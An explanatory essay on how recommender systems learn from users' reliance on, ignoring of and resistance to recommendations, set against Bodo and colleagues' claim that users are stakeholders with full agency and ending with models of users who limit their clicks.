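# Users as stakeholders in recommender systems: how relying on, ignoring and resisting recommendations shapes the algorithm

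## What a recommender system learns from the people who use it

Which recommendations people accept, ignore or resist affects what a recommender system later shows them and others. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) therefore called users stakeholders, not passive victims, and argued that judging the benefits and harms of personalization requires combining many users' experiences.

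A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, such as videos, posts, songs, products or news stories. It usually does this by predicting how that person will respond. Personalization means giving different people different selections based on data about them. Most of that data comes from the users' own earlier responses.

### One cycle, from catalogue to record

Suppose a woman opens a short-video feed and the first thing she sees is a forty-second video of someone making dumplings. Several platforms have published enough about their systems that we can trace how they choose a video like this.

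The catalogue holds far too many videos to examine closely for each viewer, so a quick first pass picks out candidates. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the candidates include videos from accounts the viewer follows, videos like those she recently interacted with, and videos from accounts similar to the ones she follows. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to between 10 and 100. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed. To find posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, one model turns her history into a list of numbers and another does the same for each post. The system then selects the posts whose lists best match hers, using the dot product, a standard measure of similarity. A viewer who watched noodle recipes last week will probably match with posts about dumplings.

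Next, a larger model estimates how likely she is to respond in various ways to each candidate. Facebook's predictions include how long she will watch a video, whether she will finish it, and whether she will hide it or ask to see less like it. X's model gives probabilities for fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it.

Ranking turns these estimates into an order. X uses a weighted sum:

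score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Liking and sharing have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. In an example with invented numbers, finishing a video counts 2, liking it 1, and pressing "Not Interested" −10. If the model gives the dumpling video a 40% chance of a finish, a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of "Not Interested", its score is 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75. A football clip with chances of 35%, 10% and 3% scores 0.70 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the dumpling video goes first. Real feeds add further rules. TikTok (2023), for instance, generally avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator.

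Some engineers have begun to merge the search for candidates with the ranking, which leaves the logic of the cycle unchanged. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes a single system built for both jobs. Since January 2026 it has served the candidate stage of one company's home feed, discovery page and short-video feed.

The video now appears on her screen, which is exposure. What she then opens, watches or reads is consumption. Engineers call each set of items shown on a screen an impression. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2023) explains why impressions are worth recording. Some of the items a person never touched are ones she saw and passed over, but many more were never shown to her, and a log of clicks alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

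When videos in a feed start by themselves, it isn't obvious when someone has begun to watch one, so engineers have to choose a threshold. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) counts a video as watched once a viewer has seen more than half of it. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, which covers Instagram's short videos, separately predicts whether someone will watch for less than three seconds and whether they will watch for longer than 95% of the people who watched videos of the same length. The comparison by length matters because a video's length skews raw watch time, a problem called duration bias that *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) discusses.

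The system then adds her response to her history, which it uses to make its next predictions. This can happen within seconds. The same survey describes a system in which a small model on the phone reorders the upcoming videos as the viewer scrolls and likes. Engineers also retrain the main model on all users' logs, a slower process. This cycle, in which recommendations affect behaviour and the recorded behaviour affects later recommendations, is called a feedback loop.

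### Watching, scrolling past, pressing "Not Interested"

Engineers sort the responses into two kinds. An explicit signal is a statement of preference, such as a like, a follow or a press of "Not Interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching a video to the end. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which explicit signals are clear but scarce and implicit ones are abundant but noisy, since a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift.

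The three responses in Bodo and colleagues' claim are reliance (accepting what the system recommends), ignoring (leaving it alone, for whatever reason) and resistance (deliberately acting to change, mislead or avoid the recommendations). The table continues the invented example. The next candidates include another dumpling video, which would also have scored 0.75, and the football clip at 0.50.

| What she does | What the log holds | Kind of signal | Prediction that moves | New score for dumplings |
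|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end (reliance) | Forty seconds of watch time | Implicit, positive | Chance of finishing: 40% to 50% | 0.95 |
| Scrolls on after two seconds (ignoring) | Two seconds of watch time | Implicit, unclear | Chance of finishing: 40% to 30% | 0.55 |
| Presses "Not Interested" (resistance) | The press itself | Explicit, negative | Chance of "Not Interested": 1% to 5% | 0.35 |

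Only the press puts football ahead of dumplings. The sizes of these changes are made up, and the changes on a real platform might be much larger or smaller.

A recommender system learns the most when people rely on its recommendations. TikTok, for example, treats finishing a longer video as a strong indicator of interest and gives it far more weight than the viewer and creator living in the same country. Ignored recommendations are harder to interpret, since a viewer who skips a video about dumplings may dislike dumplings, or her bus may have arrived. According to *CoNRec* (2026), the lack of a positive response usually means neutrality, not dislike. Pérez Maurera and colleagues reviewed 43 papers and found no agreement on whether an item that a person saw but did not interact with should count as negative, neutral or positive.

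Pressing "Not Interested" is a much clearer signal, but few people do it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) counted how often some 7,600 users of a video service reported a recommended video. About 60% did so for at most one video in a thousand, and more than 95% for at most one in a hundred. The researchers suspect that the interface discourages reporting, because it takes several taps and skipping takes one. When engineers train a model on both positive and negative responses, long runs of positive ones also tend to drown out the few negative ones, a problem the *CoNRec* developers set out to solve.

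Some forms of resistance don't rely on prediction. X's code removes posts by blocked or muted authors, and posts with muted keywords, before it scores any posts. A viewer who mutes the word "dumpling" can therefore expect not to see posts containing it. By contrast, when a user presses "Not Interested" on Instagram, Meta says the system "will attempt to filter out similar content".

People also resist recommendations without giving explicit signals. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that they now change their ordinary behaviour on purpose to steer their feeds. Our viewer may flick past a dumpling video after two seconds because she wants the app to stop offering such videos, but the log would look the same if she had stopped watching because her bus came. The log therefore only partly records whether people are relying on, ignoring or resisting recommendations.

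### One viewer's record in another viewer's feed

A person's feed depends on other people's behavior as well as their own. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines a recommender system as a function f(u, i, R), which scores item i for user u based on R, the data on interactions between all users and items. Since R includes everybody's clicks and ratings, a change in one person's entries can change the scores used for another person's feed.

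The oldest way of using R is collaborative filtering, which predicts good choices for one person from the activity of all. In a 2021 YouTube account of the company's system, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building it, gave an example. If people who like the same tennis videos as you also enjoy jazz, YouTube may recommend jazz videos to you even if you have never watched one. In the dumpling case, if viewers with similar histories finish the video and then watch videos about bread, our viewer may start seeing bread videos.

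Recommender systems also use simple counts of what other people did. Facebook predicts how long someone will watch a video partly from how many times other people have watched it to completion, and Instagram predicts whether someone will leave a video quickly partly from how often people have skipped it within two seconds. YouTube's leaflet on how it recommends videos lists "video performance signals" (whether viewers choose a video, how long they stay, whether they enjoy it) alongside signals from a person's own activity. The way earlier viewers respond to the cook's video therefore slightly affects who sees it next.

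In this way, feedback that only a few users give can improve the feeds of many who never give it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff of seven large platforms and collects public evidence, including a Facebook test from 2022. Engineers added light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to a model that predicts dislike. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

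Some users report or block content strategically to push it down for others. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms have responded by capping such signals or giving users trust scores. YouTube gives little weight to a person's shares if they share every video, including those they rate at one or two stars.

### Why platforms turned to behaviour

Early recommender systems mostly asked people for ratings. By 2016, *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) called "behaviorism" the field's dominant paradigm, meaning that systems learned from what users do, were tested by what users do, and ignored stated preferences when the two disagreed. Ekstrand and Willemsen thought the reasons were fairly clear. Ordinary use produces a lot of behavioural data, while ratings take effort, and in many applications users responded better to recommendations based on behaviour. They quoted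 Xavier Amatriain, who said, drawing on experience at Netflix, that implicit signals were "almost always" better.

The commercial evidence points the same way, if success means that people come back and stay longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, note that they compare chronological feeds with a platform's full ranking formula. That formula uses much besides predicted engagement, so the figures do not isolate the effect of learning from behaviour.

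A platform must choose which behaviour to learn from. YouTube began with clicks, found by 2011 that people often clicked on videos that disappointed them within seconds, and added watch time in 2012. Views immediately fell 20%, but the company kept the change because it thought watch time was a better sign of value. Improving one signal can still worsen another. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) reports that on a live video platform, new models that looked better on both watch time and interactions in offline tests repeatedly raised watch time but lowered interactions when deployed to real users.

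Ekstrand and Willemsen argued that when someone says one thing and does another, there are two possibilities. She may not understand her own desires, in which case the system does well to follow her behaviour. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and wish to change it, in which case the system reinforces the habit she wants to lose. If our viewer tells a survey she wants less food video late at night and then watches an hour of it, the log looks identical in both cases, and a longer log of the same kind would not help tell them apart. In an example they took from a talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, the company's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a viewer who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

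Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from low-quality sources. The participants were asked to build a feed for an imagined person, and they found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximize engagement. Because the researchers screened out people who showed no such gap, the study shows how young adults explain the mismatch but provides little evidence of how common it is.

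Platforms have partly accepted the objection. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) explains that Meta combines predictions of behaviour with predictions from surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used surveys about individual items. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) stresses that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than observation. YouTube therefore trains a model on the answers it gets and predicts everyone else's, so for most viewers and videos the "stated" preference used in ranking is inferred. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between such predictions and real answers at about 0.2, which is weak.

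### Two meanings of "stakeholder"

Engineers who build recommender systems use the word "stakeholders" differently. Abdollahpouri and colleagues use it for the parties whose interests a ranking should serve: consumers, who receive the recommendations; providers, who supply the items; and the system, meaning the company that runs it. In the dumpling case these are the viewer, the cook and the platform. A ranking designed for the viewer alone should order items by her preferences. A multistakeholder ranking may deliberately depart from that order, for example to give a new cook a fair share of the audience.

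Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, extend the list of stakeholders to people who never use the system. If it suggests books to teachers, the children who end up reading them are stakeholders, and in job recommendation so are the agencies that police discrimination in hiring. This account includes anyone the system affects, whereas Bodo and colleagues count users as stakeholders because their responses shape the system and produce information about how it works. A viewer is a stakeholder on both accounts, but the child with the book is one only on Burke and colleagues' account.

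The engineers' term "multistakeholder recommendation" dates from 2017, the same year Bodo and colleagues published their article. The engineers thought their field focused too much on the end user, while Bodo and colleagues thought research on algorithms gave users too little attention. A platform could satisfy the engineers by estimating viewers' interests well and balancing them fairly against those of cooks and advertisers, even if viewers had no way to change the result.

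## The claim that users are stakeholders, and the objections to it

*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* devotes only three sentences to the claim that users are stakeholders. They explain why Bodo and colleagues, a team of lawyers, communication scientists and computer scientists at the University of Amsterdam, wanted to study users as well as algorithms. Most of the article is about a browser plug-in the team built to record what volunteers see online, and the legal and ethical problems of doing so. It was first published in 2017 in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* and has been available as a preprint since October 2025.

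### From auditing algorithms to observing people

Bodo and colleagues write about "algorithmic agents", a broader category than recommender systems that covers any software that selects, filters or ranks things for people, such as a search engine, an email filter or a social media feed. Some agents also create content for a single person. As companies came to rely on this software, a growing share of what each person saw online became unique to that person, a result Bodo and colleagues call a "personalized experience cocoon". Someone who reads the front page of a newspaper knows roughly what other readers saw that morning, but the woman with the dumpling video doesn't know whether her neighbour's feed is full of recipes or election news.

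Bodo and colleagues argue that cocoons of personalized media have produced an "algorithmic control crisis", in which societies cannot steer personalization because they cannot see what it does. They give four causes. Knowledge of what happens inside the cocoons is scattered, there are no established benchmarks for judging changes such as those in the diversity of people's news, and there is too little research on the ethics of algorithmic control and on whether existing laws work. The article deals only with the first cause. Television audiences were much easier to study, because companies such as Nielsen measured what people watched. Banks are also opaque, but they face disclosure rules, stress tests and independent audits. Bodo and colleagues did not expect personalized media to face the same in the foreseeable future.

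Auditing the algorithm is a limited remedy. Auditors who read a system's code learn little about what it does with a particular set of data, and discrimination can emerge in training without appearing in any line of code. They can instead use scripted accounts, often called sock puppets, to see how the platform reacts to fixed patterns of use, but these accounts may not resemble real people. Even an auditor who understood the algorithm completely would have to imagine every kind of user in every circumstance to work out its effects.

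Bodo and colleagues therefore wanted to start from people. A person may get news from television, print, search engines and feeds, and a study of any one algorithm misses how these combine. People who rely on, ignore or resist recommendations, they write, are "key stakeholders, with full agency" rather than passive victims. Users' interactions with the software shape it and produce information about how it works. The researchers conclude that no one can fully see the actual benefits and harms of personalization without aggregating such individual observations.

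### Four claims that can fail separately

The passage contains four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People respond to recommendations in different ways | Interviews, surveys and records of real use | Nearly everyone takes whatever comes first |
| Their responses change the system | Mathematical models, and live tests in which scripted accounts respond differently | Feeds stay the same whatever the accounts do |
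| Their responses yield information about the system | Comparisons between what people infer from their feeds and how the system behaves in tests | People's inferences are no better than guesses |
| Only aggregated individual observations show the actual benefits and harms | Records from many people, compared with audits, company documents and single cases | Another source shows the same benefits and harms equally well |

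A log does not show why someone scrolled on, so researchers also have to ask users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), for example, includes survey questions on whether people have ever liked or watched something so that it would show up in their future recommendations, and whether they have ever avoided something so that the platform would recommend it less.

The claim that users' responses change the system could mean that they change a person's own feed, other people's feeds, or the rules by which the platform ranks. Earlier models of how recommendations and opinions influence each other assumed passive users who always consume what the platform recommends. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can react, and identifies conditions under which someone who consumes less as a result still does better than a passive user. Live tests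 would be needed to show whether those conditions hold on a real platform.

Of the four claims, the one about aggregation is the easiest to challenge, because of the word "only". In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) describes a leaked Facebook strategy document, according to which the company could tell from posts and activity when young people felt stressed, defeated or useless. Anyone who reads that can see a risk of harm without pooling anybody's browsing records. Researchers would need observations of many people, however, to find out how many young people the company's advertisers reached in that state and what happened to them. Aggregation therefore seems necessary for measuring how far a harm extends, but not for discovering that it may exist.

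Aggregation is also not enough by itself. If pooled records showed that people with personalized feeds saw a fifth less political news, researchers would still need a benchmark to call that a harm. Bodo and colleagues list the lack of benchmarks among the causes of the crisis. They also planned to use surveys, interviews and focus groups alongside the plug-in. They describe monitoring a representative sample of people as the "second best" option, because outsiders cannot get the data the companies hold.

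### How full is "full agency"?

Agency here means the capacity to act on one's own purposes. The phrase "full agency" fits poorly with an earlier passage in the article, where Bodo and colleagues write that algorithmic agents have "unprecedented control" over society and people's lives. Three objections suggest that users have less than full agency.

One objection is that people choose only among options that the platform has already selected. The woman can finish the dumpling video or flick past it, but unless she goes looking, she will not come across the videos that the system dropped before ranking. Flicking past also gives the system no information about what she would rather have seen. Defenders of user agency can answer that the selection partly reflects what she and others did before. Helberger, Pierson and Poell (2018), in *Governing online platforms*, point out that people on social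 media influence what they see through the friends they choose and the posts they read. They write that platforms shape users' activity but do not determine it. This is a good answer to the claim that users are powerless, but it does not establish full agency, because her earlier responses were mostly to things the platform had selected.

Platforms also set the algorithm's goals. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times as much. If our viewer never comments, her predicted chance of commenting falls, but the weight on comments stays at three because the company's staff set it. Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe that a single organization runs any given recommender system and so, trivially, intends the system to represent its own interests.

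But companies do depend on their users. Bruns (2025), in *User Datafication vs. User Agency in Algorithmic Media*, reports a conference talk in which the media scholar Susanne Eichner noted that Netflix viewers have influence through their choice to subscribe, and that regulators and the stock market have influence too. Platforms can also give users some control over the weights. Skyfeed and Graze let people write their own feeds for the social network Bluesky, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) presents an interface that adjusts the feed to the basic values people state. So whether the objection holds depends on how a platform is designed. It holds for most people on the large platforms, who can leave, or answer a survey if the company sends one, but cannot rewrite the formula.

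The third objection is that opacity leaves people unsure whether they influence their recommendations. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, cites research in which even placebo controls, which do nothing, made users more satisfied. Someone who cannot tell a working control from a fake one has little reason to believe that she is steering her feed. More information may not be enough. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) reports that people who became acutely aware of how a system behaved and what data it collected still felt powerless when they could not intervene.

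One reply is that users can influence a system without understanding it, since a skipped video changes its predictions whether or not the viewer knows. But influence that the viewer neither intends nor notices is a weak form of agency. A better reply is that Bodo and colleagues already assume opacity, and want to pool observations precisely because no one can see beyond their own cocoon. Opacity therefore strengthens their case for aggregation, even though it weakens their case for full agency.

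Natali Helberger, a co-author of the 2017 article, later took a bleaker view. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) describe digital vulnerability as "a universal state of defencelessness" caused by power imbalances in online markets. A shop that profiles its customers can learn which kind of persuasion works on each one, so anyone may become vulnerable. Helberger and her colleagues add that the risk is unequal, because people with technical knowledge are less likely to be misled. Their subject is online commerce, and a video feed may exploit people less directly than a sales page does. Still, their account of limited and unequal power to resist fits the objections much better than "full agency" does.

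### The price of control

König argues that letting users set a platform's weights themselves would have its own drawback, because controlling an algorithm means describing oneself in its terms.

If the woman's feed had sliders for diversity, popularity and negative content, using them well would require her to translate how diverse she wants her feed to be into a setting, and to know how much popularity she would trade for that diversity. She probably has no such numbers in mind, so she would try some settings, look at the results and adjust. Leaving the sliders alone would not avoid the problem, since the default is also a setting. König calls this process "a sort of psychometric test that users administer to themselves". The woman learns to see her tastes as quantities, and a company that makes money from data learns more about her.

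König's best evidence comes from a study outside recommender systems, of a service that delivers surplus food to non-profit organizations. The researchers asked people with a stake in the service to help design the algorithm that decides who gets which donation, for instance by saying whether a district's poverty rate should count twice as much as the travel time. Some participants noticed that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and said that scoring each factor helped them reconcile their conflicting beliefs. Having to think like the algorithm seems to have made their views clearer. König accepts that people can benefit from this, but argues that most people who try to correct a biased feed are not looking for self-knowledge.

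The argument is weaker than it looks, because without sliders the system still describes the woman, based on her watch time and in terms she never sees. If she enters the description herself, she can at least read and change it. König's point is therefore a better argument for letting people use their own vocabulary than for denying them control. The interface based on basic values partly allows this, although people still have to say how much each value matters to them.

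A harder problem is that people may not know what to ask for. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) notes that existing controls are designed for users who know which adjustment to make, but sometimes users only know that something feels off. Brown suggests a recommender that people could talk to, so that they could ask to see more of something or say what is wrong. Today's language models are good enough at conversation to make this practical, and users would have much less need to translate what they want into slider settings. König's worry about surveillance would remain, since a company could learn a great deal from such conversations.

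### When a feed tells people who they are

König worries about people learning to see themselves the way an algorithm represents them. Brown thinks this sometimes helps them. Brown writes about authenticity, which in this account consists of acting on the desires one endorses on reflection and understanding oneself.

Recommender systems tend to interfere with the first part. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Brown distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Behaviour is poor evidence of second-order desires, so a system that learns only from behaviour may keep supplying what the person would prefer not to want, as Ekstrand and Willemsen also warned.

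But a feed can also prompt people to ask questions about themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, objects to people deferring to algorithms about their own minds, because an algorithm generalizes from groups, and what someone believes or wants is up to that person. Brown replies that House did not defer, because she took the recommendations as a reason to ask a question that only she could answer.

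For this to work, the person needs some idea of why the recommendations appeared. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslims. Farah concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her conservative relatives, but the system chose the posts because of her London neighbourhood. An explanation such as "people like you watched this" would not help her, because she needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address.

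Brown's two cases, House's real one and Farah's invented one, show that both outcomes are possible but not how common either is. Farah's case bears on Bodo and colleagues' claim that responses yield information about the system, because the conclusion she drew about the algorithm from her feed was wrong. If House had chosen everything in her feeds, she might never have seen the playlist, a drawback of user control that König does not discuss. Brown proposes that the system state the pattern it has found and ask whether the person wants more, which preserves the surprise and gives her a say in what follows.

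### Agency shared between person and system

Some scholars reject the premise, shared by both sides so far, that agency is something users have more or less of. In the talk that Bruns reports, Eichner describes "data loops", in which companies collect and analyse data on users and feed the results back to them, users respond, and both influence the outcome. The company usually has the advantage, but users can exploit breaks in the system if they know something about how it works and think about it. Eichner's account is close to Bodo and colleagues' idea that people and algorithms shape society together, but it does not use the word "full".

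In *Beyond possessive agency*, the legal scholar Will Mbioh (2025) disputes the assumption in British and European law that agency is something each person has within them. European Union law, for example, obliges platforms to let people opt out of personalized recommendations, which assumes that users have a will of their own and need only the means to exercise it. Mbioh argues that modern recommenders predict behaviour so well that there is almost no gap between what the system expects and what people do. On this view, the feeling of being drawn to the next video belongs neither to the person nor to the platform alone. Borrowing from the theorist Karen Barad, Mbioh says that agency arises between them.

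The inference from prediction to shared agency is doubtful. If I can predict that a friend will order coffee, it doesn't follow that I had any part in the order. Mbioh also explains the systems' accuracy by the law of large numbers, which makes averages over many people stable, and concedes that one person's behaviour is too noisy to predict this way. Good predictions about millions of viewers therefore do not show that any particular viewer's choice was only partly hers. Showing that would take evidence that her choices change when the recommendations change, and that the recommendations change when her choices do. Researchers can test for both effects, and Eichner's loop requires only these two.

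AI agents add a third party to the loop. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Spotify, points out that programs built on language models increasingly browse, compare and buy things for people, so the recipient of a recommendation may not be a person. If an agent looks at ten hotels and books the last, the log may contain nine rejections that the traveller never made. Anyone who treats responses as evidence of what users want will then need to know whether a person or an agent responded.

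### Responsibility and harm

Calling users stakeholders can make it sound as if they are to blame. If people shape their feeds, a company can say that they get the feeds they deserve. Bodo and colleagues come close to saying this in a footnote about complaints that Google served racist search results and advertisements, where they write that algorithms "learn and reflect the values of their users". The worry also applies to people who make videos. *Learning the algorithm* (2026) notes that YouTube creators work hard to figure out how the algorithm behaves, while research has paid less attention to the structural side of their situation.

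Helberger, Pierson and Poell divide responsibility among platforms, users and governments. They treat platforms as a case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who should answer for it. The diversity of someone's news on Facebook, for example, depends both on the platform's design and on what the person and their friends read and share. The three argue that users can fairly be held responsible only if they have enough capacity, knowledge and freedom, that platforms must create those conditions, and that governments must set the legal framework. Platforms can inform users, as eBay does with tutorials for sellers, but their larger duty concerns the design of features such as ranking and reporting tools.

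By this standard, a viewer who can only watch, skip or press a button bears little responsibility for her feed, and the company that chose the weights bears a lot. The trouble with the original claim is that it gives users full agency. A person with full agency would have all the capacity, knowledge and freedom that responsibility requires, and could fairly take the blame for a bad feed. A person with some agency can be a stakeholder without deserving that blame.

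A user can both influence recommendations and be harmed by them. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) adapts a classic definition from the management scholar R. Edward Freeman, under which a stakeholder is anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the delivery of recommendations. Either harm or influence is therefore enough to make someone a stakeholder. Some stakeholders may be harmed without having any influence, such as the people a recommended news story is about, whom *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) counts as stakeholders.

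Bodo and colleagues had some reason to avoid the word "victim". Writing on vulnerability, Helberger, Sax and colleagues report the criticism that singling out groups as inherently weak is stigmatizing and patronizing. But one can drop the label without denying the harm, and people who are harmed often act against it. Brown describes an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. These people had been using their phones more than they wanted to, and they cut back once they had a tool that worked.

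In other cases the influence makes the harm worse. Mbioh observes that every action or inaction on a video platform helps to train the system, so users train it to hold their own attention and that of people like them. If our viewer stays up until two in the morning watching videos she wishes she had skipped, she loses sleep, and her watch time makes the system slightly better at keeping other people watching late at night.

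## Models of a single user who accepts, ignores or plans ahead

Users' responses can change a recommender system only if the system infers something from them. Mathematical models of one user and one system let us work out what the system would infer if the user behaved in a given way, and what would follow. They do not measure how many users behave that way.

### What a skipped item tells the system

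Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Positive Signals* that a skip may come from dislike, but also from inattention or circumstances. Suppose 1,000 people receive an item, 300 of them look at it, 20% of those like it, and everyone who likes it clicks. The system records 60 clicks. If it counts every non-click as a dislike, it estimates the item's appeal at 6% instead of 20%.

Search engine designers know this problem well, because people look at the top results far more often than at the lower ones. The usual remedy starts from the "examination assumption" that nobody clicks on an item without looking at it first. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) describes how to train a ranking system on clicks, each weighted by the inverse of the probability that people looked at the item. In the example 30% of people looked, so each click counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3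 clicks. The 60 clicks then stand for 200 people in 1,000, or 20%, which is the right answer. According to *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021), a system trained on correctly weighted clicks converges to the one that engineers would get from explicit ratings.

This works if people who look always click on what they like and never click on anything else. Both assumptions can fail. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) accounts for people who trust the ranking and therefore click on high-placed items against their own preferences. If 5% of the 240 people who looked and didn't like the item click anyway, the system records 72 clicks instead of 60. People may also avoid clicking on things they like because they don't want a feed full of similar items. If a quarter of the 60 who like the item do this, the system records 45 clicks.

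| What people who looked do | Clicks | Estimate if every non-click is a dislike | Estimate corrected for not looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click exactly when they like the item | 60 | 6% | 20% |
| Sometimes click out of trust | 72 | 7.2% | 24% |
| Sometimes hold back | 45 | 4.5% | 15% |

The true appeal is 20% in every row. The correction accounts for people who never looked, but not for the fifteen people who looked, liked the item and decided not to click. In the system's data, they look the same as people who disliked it.

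Skips are still useful on average. Cheng and colleagues at Tencent took models that predict clicks from a person's past positive responses and replaced some of those responses with recent skips, keeping the history the same length. On three public data sets and with five model designs, this produced improvements of 1.9% to 9.6% in a standard measure of how well the models rank clicked items above unclicked ones. Skips help partly because they are so common. Positive responses made up only 7.4% of the records in one of the data sets and 6.3% in another. They also point out that a skip is more informative about a candidate similar to the skipped item, so a skipped recipe is better evidence about the next recipe than about a football clip.

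These gains measure how well a model predicts the next response, not whether it identifies the reason for the last one. If our viewer skips dumpling videos she likes so that they don't take over her feed, a model that predicts she will skip the next one will be correct, but it will misrepresent her taste.

### A user who clicks less to protect an opinion

People may also hold back because they are wary of what the content does to them. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, the engineers Atefeh Mollabagher and Parinaz Naghizadeh model someone whose opinion moves towards the things they click on. The opinion, x, is a number between −1 (firmly against a new tax, say) and +1 (firmly in favour). Each recommended article has a position u on the same scale. The person starts with an "innate" opinion x₀, and after each article the opinion becomes:

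with a click: xₖ = αx₀ + βxₖ₋₁ + (1 − α − β)uₖ₋₁

without a click: xₖ = [α/(α + β)]x₀ + [β/(α + β)]xₖ₋₁

Here α is the weight of the innate opinion and β the weight of the most recent one. When the person clicks on an article, the formula also includes the article's position. Without a click, it includes only the person's own opinions, so x drifts back towards x₀.

For example, a woman who is firmly against the tax (x₀ = −1) might use a platform that recommends only articles firmly in favour of it (u = +1), with α = β = 0.2. If she clicks on everything, her opinion goes from −1 to 0.2 after one article, then to 0.44 and 0.488, and settles at 0.5, which is moderately in favour. If she then stops clicking, each step moves her opinion half of the remaining distance back to −1, giving −0.25, −0.63, −0.81 and so on.

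She cares both about enjoying the articles and about remaining herself, and her utility combines the two:

U = λ × (average enjoyment per article offered) − (1 − λ) × |final opinion − x₀|

She cares mostly about enjoyment when λ is near 1 and mostly about not drifting when it is near 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh divide time into blocks of equal length and let her click for the first part of each block and abstain for the rest. They compare three policies. Under the fixed policy, she clicks on the same number of articles in every block, possibly all of them. Under the decreasing policy, she divides that number by a constant after each block until she stops clicking. Under the adaptive policy, she reduces the number only when a block ends with her opinion too far from x₀.

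Suppose each block contains eight articles and she clicks on all of them in the first. If she halves the number each time, she clicks on 4, 2, 1 and then none, and her opinion returns to −1. If she is adaptive, tolerates a drift of up to 0.3 and makes one fewer click whenever her drift exceeds that, her first four blocks end at 0.5, −0.25, −0.63 and −0.81. The last is below her limit of −0.7, so she keeps clicking on five articles per block. The table gives the long-run results, counting each click as one unit of enjoyment.

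| Policy | Clicks per block | Opinion at the end of a block | Utility if λ = 0.5 | Utility if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 8 of 8 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Taper off | 0 of 8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapt | 5 of 8 | −0.81 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

To protect her opinion, she gives up all the enjoyment if she tapers off and three-eighths of it if she adapts. With these numbers, adapting is better for her than clicking on everything as long as λ is below about 0.78. Above that, she would rather click on everything and let her opinion move.

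The adaptive policy would be worse for her than its utility in the table suggests, because the utility formula counts only her final opinion and leaves out the swings before it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that her opinion stays within the tolerance in the long run, but only at the ends of blocks. In the example, five clicks in a row bring her opinion back up to almost 0.5 in every block, before three abstentions bring it down again. Her average opinion over all eight steps is about 0.06, very slightly in favour of the tax.

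The return to −1 also comes from an assumption. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh require α to be at least as large as β, citing psychological work on "hedonic adaptation", the tendency to go back to a baseline after a change. If α were zero, a user who stopped clicking would keep whatever opinion she had reached instead of returning to −1. Their utility formula also counts every change of mind as a loss, which is a strange choice because it leaves someone persuaded by a good article worse off.

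Most importantly, the platform in these proofs always recommends the same thing, whatever the user does. The results can therefore show how she protects herself from the system, but not how she could change it.

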